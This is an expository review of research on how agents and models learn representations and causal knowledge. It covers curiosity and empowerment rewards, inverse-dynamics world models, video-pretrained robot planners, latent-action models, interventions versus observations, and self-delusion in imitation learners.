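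The software gave the agents the positions of visible objects, so they did not learn to see, and the result is about predictions rather than visual concepts. Kim and colleagues trained some networks on prerecorded data, but they did so to compare two network designs. They did not run a yoked control, which would have trained the same world model on the best agent's recordings.

One behavior, peekaboo, could not be captured in a dataset independent of the observer, because the object hid when the agent looked at it and came out when the agent looked away. A yoked learner could still learn that looking makes the object hide if it received another agent's full record, including that agent's turns. But the record would contain only the reactions that the other agent had provoked.

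The DreamerV3 experiment described earlier is the closest to a yoked control for curiosity. In it, passive agents trained on an explorer's records sometimes matched agents that had trained online. But the experiment measured task performance, and the two kinds of agent could have performed equally well with different representations.

### Curiosity that depends on the representation

An agent can only be curious about differences it represents. If it represents two rooms as the same, the second room is not new to it. Its representation therefore affects what it chooses to observe, and what it observes changes its representation. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, studied this loop in small grid worlds with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice.

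The first agents had a fixed code that listed only their position and the direction they faced. Agents rewarded for information gain explored the most, but often died by sliding off the ice into lava. Adding a reward for empowerment made exploration safer.

The researchers then used DreamerV3 agents, which had to learn their own code from pictures. One of the rewards was for novelty, measured by how rarely the agent had been in a state. For example, an agent earns −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits for a state that accounts for one in eight of its visits. Because the code was learned, it kept changing slightly during training, so familiar places counted as new and the agents collected the reward without going anywhere. These agents had the least varied observations and actions of all the agents.

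The researchers also used "information gain" differently for these agents. Here it meant the difference between the code for a new observation and the code the model had predicted. This is easier to calculate than a change in beliefs about how the world works, but random events can keep producing a difference after there is nothing left to learn. What an agent will look at therefore can't be reliably predicted from the name of its reward.

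After this training, Mantiuk and colleagues put the agents in new layouts and rewarded them only for an outside task. Novelty and information gain prepared the agents best for predictable worlds, and empowerment prepared them best for unpredictable ones. Combining information gain and empowerment generally worked at least as well as using either alone. These scores depend on the agents' habits as well as their world models, so they don't show which reward produced the best representation. The study also had no passive control, which would be particularly interesting here because a network with different starting weights would develop a different code, so visits that were new to the active agent might not be new to the passive one. The passive network could still learn from those visits if they covered enough of the world.

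### Exploring and exploiting in a maze

*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) directly examined the representations that different kinds of exploration produce. The agents moved through a tree-shaped maze with 127 locations and water at the end of one branch. They all had the same learning rule and the same world model, which predicted the next location and the chance of a reward there.

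The agents differed only in how they divided their time between exploring and exploiting. When exploring, an agent favored the moves it expected to most reduce the uncertainty in its internal code. When exploiting, it headed for where its model predicted water. After reaching the water, it had to explore again for at least seven steps. The researchers varied the probability, p, that an exploring agent would switch to exploiting at any step.

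Agents that never switched learned the maze's layout best, and predictions of the next location got worse as p increased. The agents that reached the water fastest had a p of about 0.025 to 0.05. Agents that exploited much more were slower because they followed a poor map of the rewards and did not explore enough to correct it. Many of them never reliably identified where the water was. The researchers had programmed what the agents pursued, so these results show differences in knowledge, not in goals.

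Shilova and colleagues measured the internal codes in three ways. They checked whether the code changed in a consistent direction as an agent went deeper into the maze, and whether inward and outward moves had separate codes. They also measured how direct the code's path was while the agent moved steadily in one direction, by dividing the path's length by the distance between its start and end. A straight path gives 1, while three steps of length 1 that end a distance of 2 from the start give 3 / 2 = 1.5. Averaged over 30 runs, exploratory agents had more orderly codes on all three measures, although the training rule did not reward order.

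The same paper includes something close to a passive control. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on the recorded paths of individual thirsty mice in a real maze of the same shape, keeping the training rule the same and roughly matching the amount of experience. These models did not choose their paths, but those trained on mice that had visited the maze more evenly still developed orderly codes like those of the exploratory agents, while models trained on mice with narrower habits resembled agents that exploited somewhat more.

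The mice were not randomly assigned to explore, so their paths may have differed in other ways that affected the codes. But the mice could not have been choosing their paths to reduce a computer model's uncertainty. If a passive model can develop an orderly code from such a path, then wide coverage probably matters more for this kind of representation than whether the model chose its own data. Replaying an exploratory agent's path to a model with different starting weights would test this directly.

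## Representations organized around what the agent can control

Control-relevant features are those that an agent can change or that affect what it can change. For a robot in a kitchen, these include a mug, which it can move, and the wetness of the floor, which changes how its wheels turn. Sunlight on the wall is not control-relevant, because the robot cannot change it and it does not affect what the robot can do. A learner that represented only control-relevant features would have less to predict, and its concepts would depend on its abilities, much as O'Regan and Noë's theory suggests. It would also fail to represent anything people valued that was not control-relevant.

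Two papers from 2026 report representations of roughly this kind. In one, networks learned from recordings someone else had made. In the other, agents collected their own data while trying to gain as much control as possible, and the paper argues that this kind of interaction is essential. The results conflict less than they seem to, because "interaction" covers several things that can occur separately.

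### Inferring the action from what changed

Ivashkov and colleagues trained three networks together on recordings that pair each action with the pictures before and after it. An encoder turns the pictures into codes, z before the action and z′ after it. A forward model, g, predicts z′ from z and the action a. An inverse dynamics model, h, infers the action from z and z′. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce

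loss = ‖g(z, a) − z′‖² + λ ‖h(z, z′) − a‖²

The first term is the forward loss. The second is the inverse loss, and λ sets its weight.

With the forward loss alone, the encoder can collapse and give every picture the same code, as happened when the researchers set λ to zero in their simplest test world. The inverse loss prevents this. For example, if each action is a step of −1 or +1 with equal probability and all codes are the same, the inverse model can do no better than guess 0, which gives an average squared error of 1. The error can fall below 1 only if the codes before and after the step differ in a way that depends on the step, so the encoder has to keep some information about where things are.

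If the environment also contained a lamp that turned on or off at random at every step, recording the lamp as 0 or 1 would not help the inverse model, because the lamp has nothing to do with the action. It would increase the forward loss, because the best prediction, ½, is always wrong by ½ and adds ¼ to the squared error. The encoder could avoid that error by ignoring the lamp, without increasing the inverse loss.

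This reasoning is weaker for things the agent can't affect but can easily predict, such as the second hand of a clock. Including the hand in the code would barely increase the forward loss and would not reduce the inverse loss, so the two losses don't determine whether the code includes it. The distractors in the paper's toy worlds all moved at random, which is the easier case.

### Dots and triangles

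The simplest of these worlds was a white square with colored dots on it. Each of the encoder's codes consisted of 64 numbers, but when the actions could move one dot anywhere on the square, the codes varied in only two independent directions. Plotted along those two directions, the codes formed a nearly square grid that matched the dot's positions, although the network had not been taught the concept of position.

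The code used four dimensions when the actions moved two dots separately. It used two when both dots always moved together, and also two when the actions controlled one dot and the other moved at random. The hardest version had two separately controlled dots, a linked pair and a random dot, and the code used six dimensions. That matches two dimensions for each separate dot, two for the pair and none for the random dot.

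In another test, a triangle moved and turned in every condition, but the recordings listed different changes as actions. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a separate network to redraw the picture from the code. When the recordings listed both the movements and the turns, the redrawn triangle was sharp and pointed the right way. When they listed only the movements, the result was a round blur in the right place. The code contained the triangle's position but not its orientation. When the recordings listed no actions at all, the code collapsed.

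This comes close to isolating what a log of actions contributes. None of the networks chose anything, and the triangle behaved the same way throughout, so the log determined which distinctions the networks learned. But the result depends on the training rule. The network without actions collapsed because this rule has no other way to prevent it, and networks that learn from video by other rules do not collapse.

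### Planning with the code

A control-centered code should make planning easier. To plan, the system encodes the current picture and a picture of the goal, predicts the final code for many possible action sequences, and picks the sequence whose final code is closest to the goal's. Ivashkov and colleagues compared their method with one that uses the same encoder and forward model but prevents collapse by spreading the codes evenly in all directions, regardless of the actions. The two methods did about equally well on three two-dimensional tasks. On a task where a simulated robot arm moved a cube, planning succeeded 84% of the time with the control-centered code and 59% with the evenly spread one.

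The comparison may make the new method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose λ separately for each task, with values from 0.1 to 30, but used a single weight for the other method on all tasks. Performance depended heavily on λ. The value that worked best for moving between two rooms made planning with a jointed arm perform almost no better than random.

The control-centered code also had a perhaps unexpected weakness in a task where a small round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation. The researchers tested how well a linear formula could recover the block's orientation from each code, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The control-centered code scored 0.664, and the evenly spread one 0.931. A small neural network recovered more, with scores of 0.882 and 0.987, so much of the information was present but harder to extract.

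The agent can turn the block, so the block's orientation is control-relevant, and the task depends on it. But the inverse loss probably does little to make the encoder record it precisely. The actions move the pusher, and the pusher's positions before and after an action are usually enough to infer that action. The block turns only when the pusher touches it. The method favors information that reveals the latest action, which is narrower than everything the agent can control.

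Considering only one step at a time can cause a more basic problem. Suppose a robot on a circular track with 30 places, numbered 0 to 29, can move one place left, move one place right or stay put, and its code records only the remainder when the place number is divided by 3. Each action changes the remainder differently, so the inverse model can always identify the action, and the forward model can always predict the next remainder. Both losses are zero, yet the code gives places 0, 9 and 21 the same value.

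Some earlier methods handle this by inferring the first action of a longer journey. A robot that gets from place 0 to place 9 in nine steps must have started by going right, while one that gets to place 21 in nine steps must have started by going left, so the code has to distinguish 9 from 21. One such method, AC-State, has a proof that it recovers the controllable part of the world, assuming a finite number of states, actions with fixed effects, and recordings from a policy that explores well. Ivashkov and colleagues do not claim that the proof covers their method, which uses single steps in continuous worlds. They rely on experiments, and in the dot world the code did distinguish the positions.

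### Empowerment, or how much an agent can bring about

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, studied agents that learn without a task by maximizing empowerment, the largest amount of information an agent's choice of behavior can carry about the future state. The agent starts in a state s₀ and picks a skill Z, which is a policy it will then follow. S⁺ is the state at some later time. Empowerment is

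E(s₀) = max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

The maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent picks its skills. I is the mutual information, which is how much seeing the later state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the skill.

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with four doors and has four skills, each of which reliably takes it to a different room. If it picks them with equal probability, an observer starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the skill. Seeing which room the robot ends up in removes all that uncertainty, so the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the doors led to the same room, only three outcomes would be distinguishable, and empowerment would fall to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

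A lamp that flickers at random doubles the number of possible endings from four to eight. But the observer can't use the lamp to work out which skill the robot picked, so the robot's empowerment is still 2 bits. If the robot could switch the lamp on or off and the lamp stayed that way, the robot could choose any of the eight endings, and its empowerment would be 3 bits. Curiosity based on prediction error, by contrast, would keep rewarding the robot for watching the flickering lamp.

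To train such an agent, researchers usually add a second network, the discriminator, which predicts the skill from the starting state and a later one. The agent's reward is log₂(p/q), where p is the probability the discriminator gives the true skill and q is the probability of that skill being picked. With four equally likely skills, the reward is log₂(1/¼) = 2 bits if the discriminator gives the true skill a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gives a probability of ½. The agent therefore learns skills whose results are easy to tell apart.

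### What can follow, and how one got here

The discriminator only has to encode the features of the two states that help identify the skill. Bastankhah and colleagues call its code for the starting state the forward representation and its code for the later state the backward representation.

The forward representation groups states by what the agent can do from them. Two places in a maze that differ only in wall color get the same code. So do two versions of a video game with the jump and crouch buttons swapped, because the same outcomes are available in both. The sensorimotor world model's code would have to distinguish the two versions, because its inverse model has to predict which button was pressed, and the button that makes the player jump depends on the version.

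The backward representation groups states by how the agent could have reached them. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that is randomly locked half the time. The same routes lead to the locked door and the unlocked one, so both states give the same evidence about which skill the agent used, and they get the same backward representation. Their forward representations differ because the agent has more options when the door is unlocked.

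Existing methods usually use the same code for both purposes, which can do harm. In a very small world, Bastankhah and colleagues found two states with the same forward code but different backward codes. When they forced the backward codes to match, empowerment at the starting state fell from 0.69 nats (one bit, the value of one reliable choice between two outcomes) to 0. A choice between outcomes doesn't add to empowerment if the discriminator can't tell them apart.

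### Why an empowered agent can ignore the noise

The paper's main theorem divides the state into three parts. Take a boat on a lake. Its position, y, depends on what the sailor does. The wind, w, does not, but it affects where the boat goes. A flickering lamp on the shore, e, does neither. The theorem assumes that these parts change according to

p(next state | state, action) = p(y′ | y, w, a) × p(w′ | w) × p(e′ | e)

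Position and wind are control-relevant, but the lamp is not. By the theorem, there is always a set of skills that maximizes empowerment and in which no skill reacts to the lamp.

The proof has two parts. First, the sailor can't affect the lamp, so the lamp's later state carries no information about which skill the sailor picked. Second, reacting to the lamp doesn't widen the range of positions the sailor can reach. For example, if the lamp flickers independently from moment to moment, turning left whenever it is on gives the sailor no advantage over turning left on a private coin flip. Empowerment is higher when skills have more distinct results, so mixing behaviors in this way doesn't increase it.

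However, the theorem doesn't rule out other optimal sets of skills that react to the lamp. If a boat had two identical tillers, a sailor who used one when the lamp was on and the other when it was off would have as much empowerment as one who ignored the lamp. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore add two minimality assumptions. First, among policies with the same results, the agent uses one whose actions depend as little as possible on the state. Second, the discriminator gives two states the same code exactly when they support the same guesses about the skill. Under these assumptions, both codes ignore the lamp if it can get from any of its states to any other.

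The theorem shows that an empowered agent loses nothing by ignoring noise and, under the minimality assumptions, that its representations leave noise out. Whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question. The theorem doesn't show that the codes keep everything relevant to control, and Bastankhah and colleagues prove that in some worlds even all the codes together don't. Their guarantee that the codes keep all of it covers only a version of empowerment measured over a fixed number of future steps, in worlds where the control-relevant part is predictable and well connected.

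The experiments support the claim about noise. The researchers added noise to a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen observed through images, and trained agents with an existing empowerment method. They changed one feature at a time and measured how much the code varied. Its variance was at least about a thousand times as large for control-relevant features as for noise, so the typical change in the code was about 30 times as large. The researchers had added nothing to enforce minimality, and the codes still varied little with noise even with much larger networks. New agents that learned tasks from these codes earned more reward than agents that learned from the raw, noisy observations.

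### When the recorded policy follows the noise

Bastankhah and colleagues argue that a passive dataset can't be relied on to produce this result, and they test this in an appendix. They moved an agent through a maze with a mixture of two commands, one toward a fixed goal and one that depended on a random signal the agent could not affect. They then trained AC-State, the inverse method that infers the first action of a longer journey, on recordings of the agent. The learned code contained little information about the signal when the recorded policy was 95% independent of it, more at 60%, and still more at 20%.

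If a robot usually turns left when the lamp is on, the lamp is evidence about which way the robot turned. An inverse model can use that evidence whenever the pictures leave doubt about the action. There is more doubt over many steps than over a single, clearly visible one, so the sensorimotor world model may be less vulnerable than AC-State. But Ivashkov and colleagues warn of the same danger in their own method, where a biased policy could link actions to things the agent does not control.

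From this and their theory, Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that interaction aimed at gaining control is "essential for learning useful invariance properties". The dot world is a counterexample to the broadest reading of that claim, because its encoder ignored a randomly moving dot without choosing any of its observations. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Learner receives the actions | Actions depend on the noise | Learner chooses its data | What the code does |
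|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot world with a random dot | Yes | No | No | Drops the random dot |
| Triangle with only its movements listed | In part | No | No | Drops the orientation |
| AC-State, policy 95% independent of noise | Yes | Slightly | No | Largely ignores the noise |
| AC-State, policy 20% independent of noise | Yes | Strongly | No | Keeps the noise |
| Empowerment agent | Yes | Not in the theory's minimal solutions | Yes | Largely ignores the noise |

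Inverse methods like these need to know the actions, as the triangle experiment shows, and they need recordings from a policy whose actions don't follow the noise, as the AC-State test shows. Neither experiment suggests that the learner has to choose the actions itself. Empowerment has the advantage of providing a suitable policy when nobody knows in advance which features are noise, but a passive learner could then use the recordings.

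A yoked experiment could check this by training a second discriminator, with different starting weights, on an empowerment agent's saved observations and skills. The second discriminator would probably ignore the noise too, because each record is labeled with the skill the agent was using. The passive Atari agents had no labels for the actions missing from their data. Bastankhah and colleagues did not run the yoked experiment.

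An easier way to make actions independent of the noise is to choose them at random, as Ivashkov and colleagues did to make the dot-world data. But random actions accomplish little in larger worlds. The randomly acting agent in Haber and colleagues' experiment hardly ever had an object within reach, so recordings of it would contain little about objects for any method to learn. An agent that seeks control could have an advantage because it has a reason to go where its actions make a difference.

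The empowerment theory covers choices about what to do but not choices about what to sense, because it assumes that the agent observes the complete state at every moment. A robot that turns its camera to find a mug behind a kettle gains knowledge without moving the mug, but in a fully observed world it would already have known where the mug was. The theory therefore can't show whether choosing what to sense leads to different concepts. Bastankhah and colleagues leave partly observed worlds to future work.

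### Learning from video first and from actions later

Most recorded video has no log of actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that videos show what happened but often don't specify which action caused it. Robots that learn mostly from such video therefore offer a different kind of test. If they need only a little data with actions to become useful, they must have learned many of the relevant distinctions by watching.

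In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. Training hides parts of each clip, and the network predicts their codes from the visible parts. To prevent collapse, the target codes come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new network to predict how the codes would change with a robot's actions, using less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms that people operated remotely.

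They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Much like the sensorimotor world model, it planned by searching for actions whose predicted result matched a picture of the goal. The table shows success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each. Octo is a robot model trained by imitation on over a million recorded robot episodes, then trained further on the same collection of arm recordings.

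| Task | V-JEPA 2 with action data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Because the encoder was frozen, all the visual distinctions the planner used came from passive video. This is strong evidence that a learner can acquire many control-relevant distinctions without acting and without knowing anyone's actions. However, the predictor also received the position of the robot's hand as numbers, so the encoder did not have to supply it. For the pick-and-place tasks, people also provided pictures of the intermediate steps, so the system did not have to work out that it should grasp the cup before moving it.

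The results don't show how much the million hours of video helped, because the comparison has no version that learned from the 62 hours alone. More video is also not always better. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. In one of the laboratories, a robot using Cosmos reached target positions 80% of the time but never picked up and placed an object. Cosmos was so slow that the planner could evaluate only a tenth as many options per round, which may account for some of the failures.

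Video most clearly leaves out the connection between commands and what the camera sees. The robot's base was often out of view, so the system could not always tell which direction in the picture was "forward" for the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. In one test, the action the model rated best went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have.

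An encoder that learns from video may still favor things that matter for control, because when something moves, someone is often moving it. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) estimated the positions of a simulated robot arm and the objects it was handling from different encoders' codes. The estimates were more accurate with V-JEPA 2 than with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two encoders trained on still images. But motion is only a rough guide to control. A car passing the window also moves, and without a log of actions, an encoder's training data doesn't directly show that the robot can move the cup and not the car.

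### Guessing at actions nobody recorded

Latent-action models try to infer actions that were not recorded. An inverse model takes two successive frames and produces a short code, the latent action, that describes the change between them. A forward model then predicts the second frame from the earlier frames and the latent action. Because the inverse model receives the second frame as input, it could copy the whole frame into the latent action instead of describing the change. Researchers therefore limit how much information the latent action can hold, for example by adding noise to it or by allowing only a small set of values.

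The sensorimotor world model had the true actions, so encoding the flickering lamp didn't help to infer them and only made prediction harder. A latent-action model, however, isn't given the true actions. Its forward model can't predict the flickering from earlier frames, so encoding it in the latent action reduces the prediction error. The model may then treat the flickering as someone's action. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem with leaves moving on trees. Limiting the size of the latent action helps, but the limit applies to everything unpredictable, whether or not an agent can control it.

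Garrido and colleagues trained such a model on ordinary internet video, using a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. Its latent actions captured events such as a person walking into a room, which the researchers could transfer to a different video. Latent actions limited to a small set of values did not capture such events well. Because the videos showed many different bodies, the model mostly learned changes at particular places in the picture rather than movements of particular limbs. The researchers then trained a small network to translate a robot's real commands into latent actions. With this network, the model planned manipulation and navigation tasks about as well as models trained on action-labeled data from those tasks.

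Later systems divide the work in the same way. *DreamDojo* (2026) trains a world model for robots on large amounts of human video, using latent actions as substitute labels. *OneLA* (2026) learns a single set of latent actions for driving, robotics, games and navigation, then trains small networks to translate each system's own controls into these latent actions. *Olaf-World* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that the same latent action can mean different things in different scenes by tying each latent action to the change it produces in the codes of a frozen video encoder. It reports that the model can adapt to a new set of controls with about one minute of labeled video.

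Olaf-World's one minute and V-JEPA 2's 62 hours are not comparable, because Olaf-World generates video in response to controls, while V-JEPA 2 had to move real objects. But both learned visual distinctions from video with no recorded actions, then used recordings they had not chosen to learn which commands produced which changes.

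## What can be learned about causes without intervening

V-JEPA 2 learned what a robot arm's commands do from recordings that showed what happens when someone acts on the world, which a video of waves on a beach would not show. For learning about causes, whether a recording shows the effects of someone's actions often matters more than whether the learner made it.

### A lever and a lamp

Suppose a hidden timer is on half the time. While it is on, it holds a lever down and keeps a lamp lit. While it is off, the lever is up and the lamp is dark. An observer sees the lamp lit whenever the lever is down. But someone who lowers the lever at random moments finds the lamp lit only half the time, because the lever does not affect the lamp.

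Lowering the lever by hand is an intervention, because the timer no longer determines the lever's position. In the usual notation, "do" marks an intervention:

P(lit | lever down) = 1

P(lit | do(lever down)) = ½

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the observer would see the same thing if the timer moved only the lever and the lever switched the lamp on. The two possibilities differ only in what happens when something other than the timer moves the lever.

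Passive data can still identify the lever's effect under some assumptions. Suppose the timer is in plain view, and the lever slips down by itself a tenth of the time that the timer is off. In 100 observations, the lever is down with the lamp lit 50 times and down with the lamp dark 5 times, so the lamp is lit in 91% of the cases with the lever down. But an observer who sorts the cases by timer finds the lamp always lit when the timer is on and never when it is off. Weighting each result by how often the timer is in that state gives the right answer:

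P(lit | do(down)) = Σ P(lit | down, timer) × P(timer) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This calculation, called back-door adjustment, works only if the observer has measured the common causes that matter. It also needs cases where the lever is down in each state of the timer, so without the slips the observer could not estimate the second term.

Assumptions about noise can sometimes reveal which of two variables is the cause. Suppose a cause is either −1 or +1, and its effect is the cause plus independent noise that is also −1 or +1. The effect is then −2, 0 or 2. Knowing the cause always leaves the same uncertainty about the effect, but how much the effect reveals about the cause depends on its value. If the effect is 2, the cause must be +1, but if the effect is 0, the cause could be either. This asymmetry shows which variable is the cause, and it disappears if both the cause and the noise follow a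 bell curve. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Discovery Bench* that the method's guarantee doesn't apply in their simulated worlds, because the strength of each effect varies from case to case.

### Reading about other people's experiments

Three learners could study the lever. The first sees only undisturbed events and finds the lamp lit whenever the lever is down. The second reads a log kept by someone who lowered the lever at random moments, and the third lowers it personally. The second and third both find the lamp lit half the time when the lever is lowered. In Bramley and colleagues' experiments with sliding pucks, the passive, yoked and active participants were in much the same three positions, respectively.

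Much of the text and video that models learn from puts them in the second learner's position. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results of an experiment are still experimental results when someone else reads them. So a passive learner's data need not be purely observational. Text also contains conclusions people have already drawn. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that a language model can absorb expectations about causes from scientific writing because the writers understood the causes.

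But a log of interventions can be misleading if their timing depends on something that also affects the outcome. Suppose the person keeping the log could hear the timer ticking and lowered the lever only while it ticked. The log would show that a hand moved the lever, but the lamp would be lit every time. The AC-State method had the same problem with recordings in which the agent's movements followed a random signal.

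A learner that receives both kinds of record must also weight each correctly. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) trained small language models on simulated systems in which a hidden cause could make two quantities move in opposite directions even though raising the first raised the second. The models saw four records of a system and then predicted the result of an intervention. The table shows how often they got the direction of the effect right in 50 test systems. The remaining predictions were too flat to count.

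| Records shown | Right direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 29 |
| Two observations and two interventions | 18 | 19 |
| Four interventions | 41 | 4 |

Observations alone don't settle the direction when there is a hidden cause, so the first row is not a fair test of reasoning. The second row is more informative because that model saw four interventions along with the observations. This didn't solve the problem, but when Xun deleted the observations, the model got the direction right in seven of nine systems. It had learned to use interventions, but the observations were overriding them. A much larger version got fewer directions right, but it also reversed the effect more often when it saw observations. These models were tiny by current standards, so the results show a risk of mixing observations with interventions more than they measure how today's systems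 perform.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

A passive learner could know many causal facts and still be unable to investigate a new system. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from recordings of someone else's experiments how to run its own.

Each episode involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. For the first five steps, the agent could push any variable strongly up or down and see how all five variables responded. A cue then indicated which variable to make as large as possible, and the agent chose further interventions to do so.

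During training, the agent learned only by behavior cloning from recordings of an expert that intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the causal links and then took the best action. In these recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. The researchers then let the agent act in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D. To do well when told to maximize E, the agent had to discover and use a link that none of the recordings contained.

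The agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Simple rules of thumb could also earn some reward, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four such rules. One repeated the experiment that had produced the highest value of the target. Another picked the experiment that had changed the target most, and reversed the push if the change was downward. The other two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched those of any rule. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered, the agent also experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen the expert test.

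The agent did much better than the passive Atari agents, probably for two reasons. The expert tried every variable in every episode, so the recordings covered the experiments that the agent would later need. The agent also copied actions instead of estimating their values, so it had no overestimates to act on. The researchers did not train an active agent for comparison, but they expect active training to generally produce more robust strategies. The experiment tests what the agent knows about causes and how to find them, but not which goals it acquires, because the cue supplied the goal.

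Explanations mattered more in a harder task, where the agent saw a picture of several objects. It earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one feature, either color, shape or texture, but it didn't know which feature counted. It could use a magic wand to make an object unique in one feature, then pick an object to see whether that earned the reward. During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations, such as that shape was the feature that counted. Agents trained without explanations learned much less well.

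Explanations could also teach agents which feature mattered when the rest of the data left this ambiguous. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three features, and the same held for color and texture. This suggests one reason why passive learners can learn so much from text, since people who describe what happened often explain why.

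Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a 2022 language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could identify the correct feature even when that feature had never been correct in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The result, now mainly of historical interest, showed that a model could pick up a simple experimental strategy without any reinforcement learning.

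### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A model that learns from recordings can go wrong in another way when it starts to act. Suppose an expert faces two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one, but the recording leaves out this knowledge. A model trained on such recordings will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

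When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, as its predictions about the expert suggest. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, although the real chance is one half. The expert's knowledge plays the same part here as the hidden timer. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion. The model wrongly treats its own action as evidence about the world.

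Seeing what happens next doesn't always correct the mistake. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms, each with a 20% chance of being the best. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained on the expert's play pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The table shows how to calculate the chance that arm 3 is the best after the loss.

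| How the model treats its own pull | Weight for "arm 3 is best" | Weight for each other arm | Chance that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence about what the expert knew | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.15 / 0.45 = 33% |
| As an intervention | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 / 3.25 = 8% |

If the model treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, losing makes it more confident in arm 3. In one simulated run, such a model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. It also settled on a wrong arm in a second run, but found the best one in a third. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

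To correct this, the model should leave out the factor for how likely the expert was to choose that action (0.6 or 0.1 in the table) and learn only from what follows the action. Animals may do something similar when the brain uses an efference copy to distinguish the effects of its own movements from outside events.

Training a neural network to make this correction is harder, because nobody writes the factors out for it. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what the expert would have done in the same situation. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's choice, but the game continues from the model's own choice. The model therefore learns from games in which its own earlier pulls carried no information about the best arm.

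This requires an expert who is available during training. With recordings alone, the game can't continue once the model picks an arm other than the recorded one. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's arm doesn't work either, because that recording may come from a machine with a different best arm. More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, so the engineers would have to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

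Self-delusion depends on the expert knowing something that isn't in the recording. In the five-variable task, the expert worked out the links from experiments that were also in the recording, so its actions revealed little that the agent couldn't see for itself. This helps explain why plain imitation worked there. Self-delusion also becomes negligible when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

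Web text often leaves out what its writers knew. In an example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), a language model writes that Maxwell is the author, then treats its own sentence as evidence of who the author was. If the name was only a guess, the sentence provides no new evidence.

Current chat models may be less prone to this, because they can to some extent recognize their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models process answers to the same questions. Each model was more certain of the next word in its own answers than in any other model's. A version of Llama that had only been pretrained showed no such gap. In OLMo-3, the gap first appeared after supervised training on example answers, so a model doesn't have to learn from its own output to acquire it.

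A model can recognize its own text without treating it as an intervention. Seeing its own words can reasonably make a model more certain about what it will write next, but not about who wrote something. The study measured certainty about the next word and didn't separate these two kinds of certainty. Self-delusion is a proven problem for an ideal predictor with hidden information, but how much it affects current chat models is therefore still unclear.

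### How well current models experiment

Current language models can carry out simple causal experiments well. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used machines that responded to some of four objects. The easier machines needed only one of the right objects, and the harder ones needed all of them. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in all 24 trials with the easier machines and in 22 of 24 with the harder ones. Among people who chose their own tests, 48 of 51 succeeded with the easier machines and 34 of 51 with the harder ones. An older model without extended reasoning, deepseek-chat, solved 11 of 24 easier trials and 1 of 24 harder ones.

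The researchers conclude that language models don't consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, but the study's design can't show this, because every model chose its own. They used a yoked condition, in which participants see the results of tests someone else chose, only with people.

Harder tests suggest that models are often better at interpreting experiments than at designing them. Liu and colleagues asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names, so that general knowledge wouldn't help. Suppose A raises the outcome only by raising B. Changing A then changes the outcome, but A is not a direct cause. To find out by experiment that A is not a direct cause, a model has to hold B fixed while it changes A.

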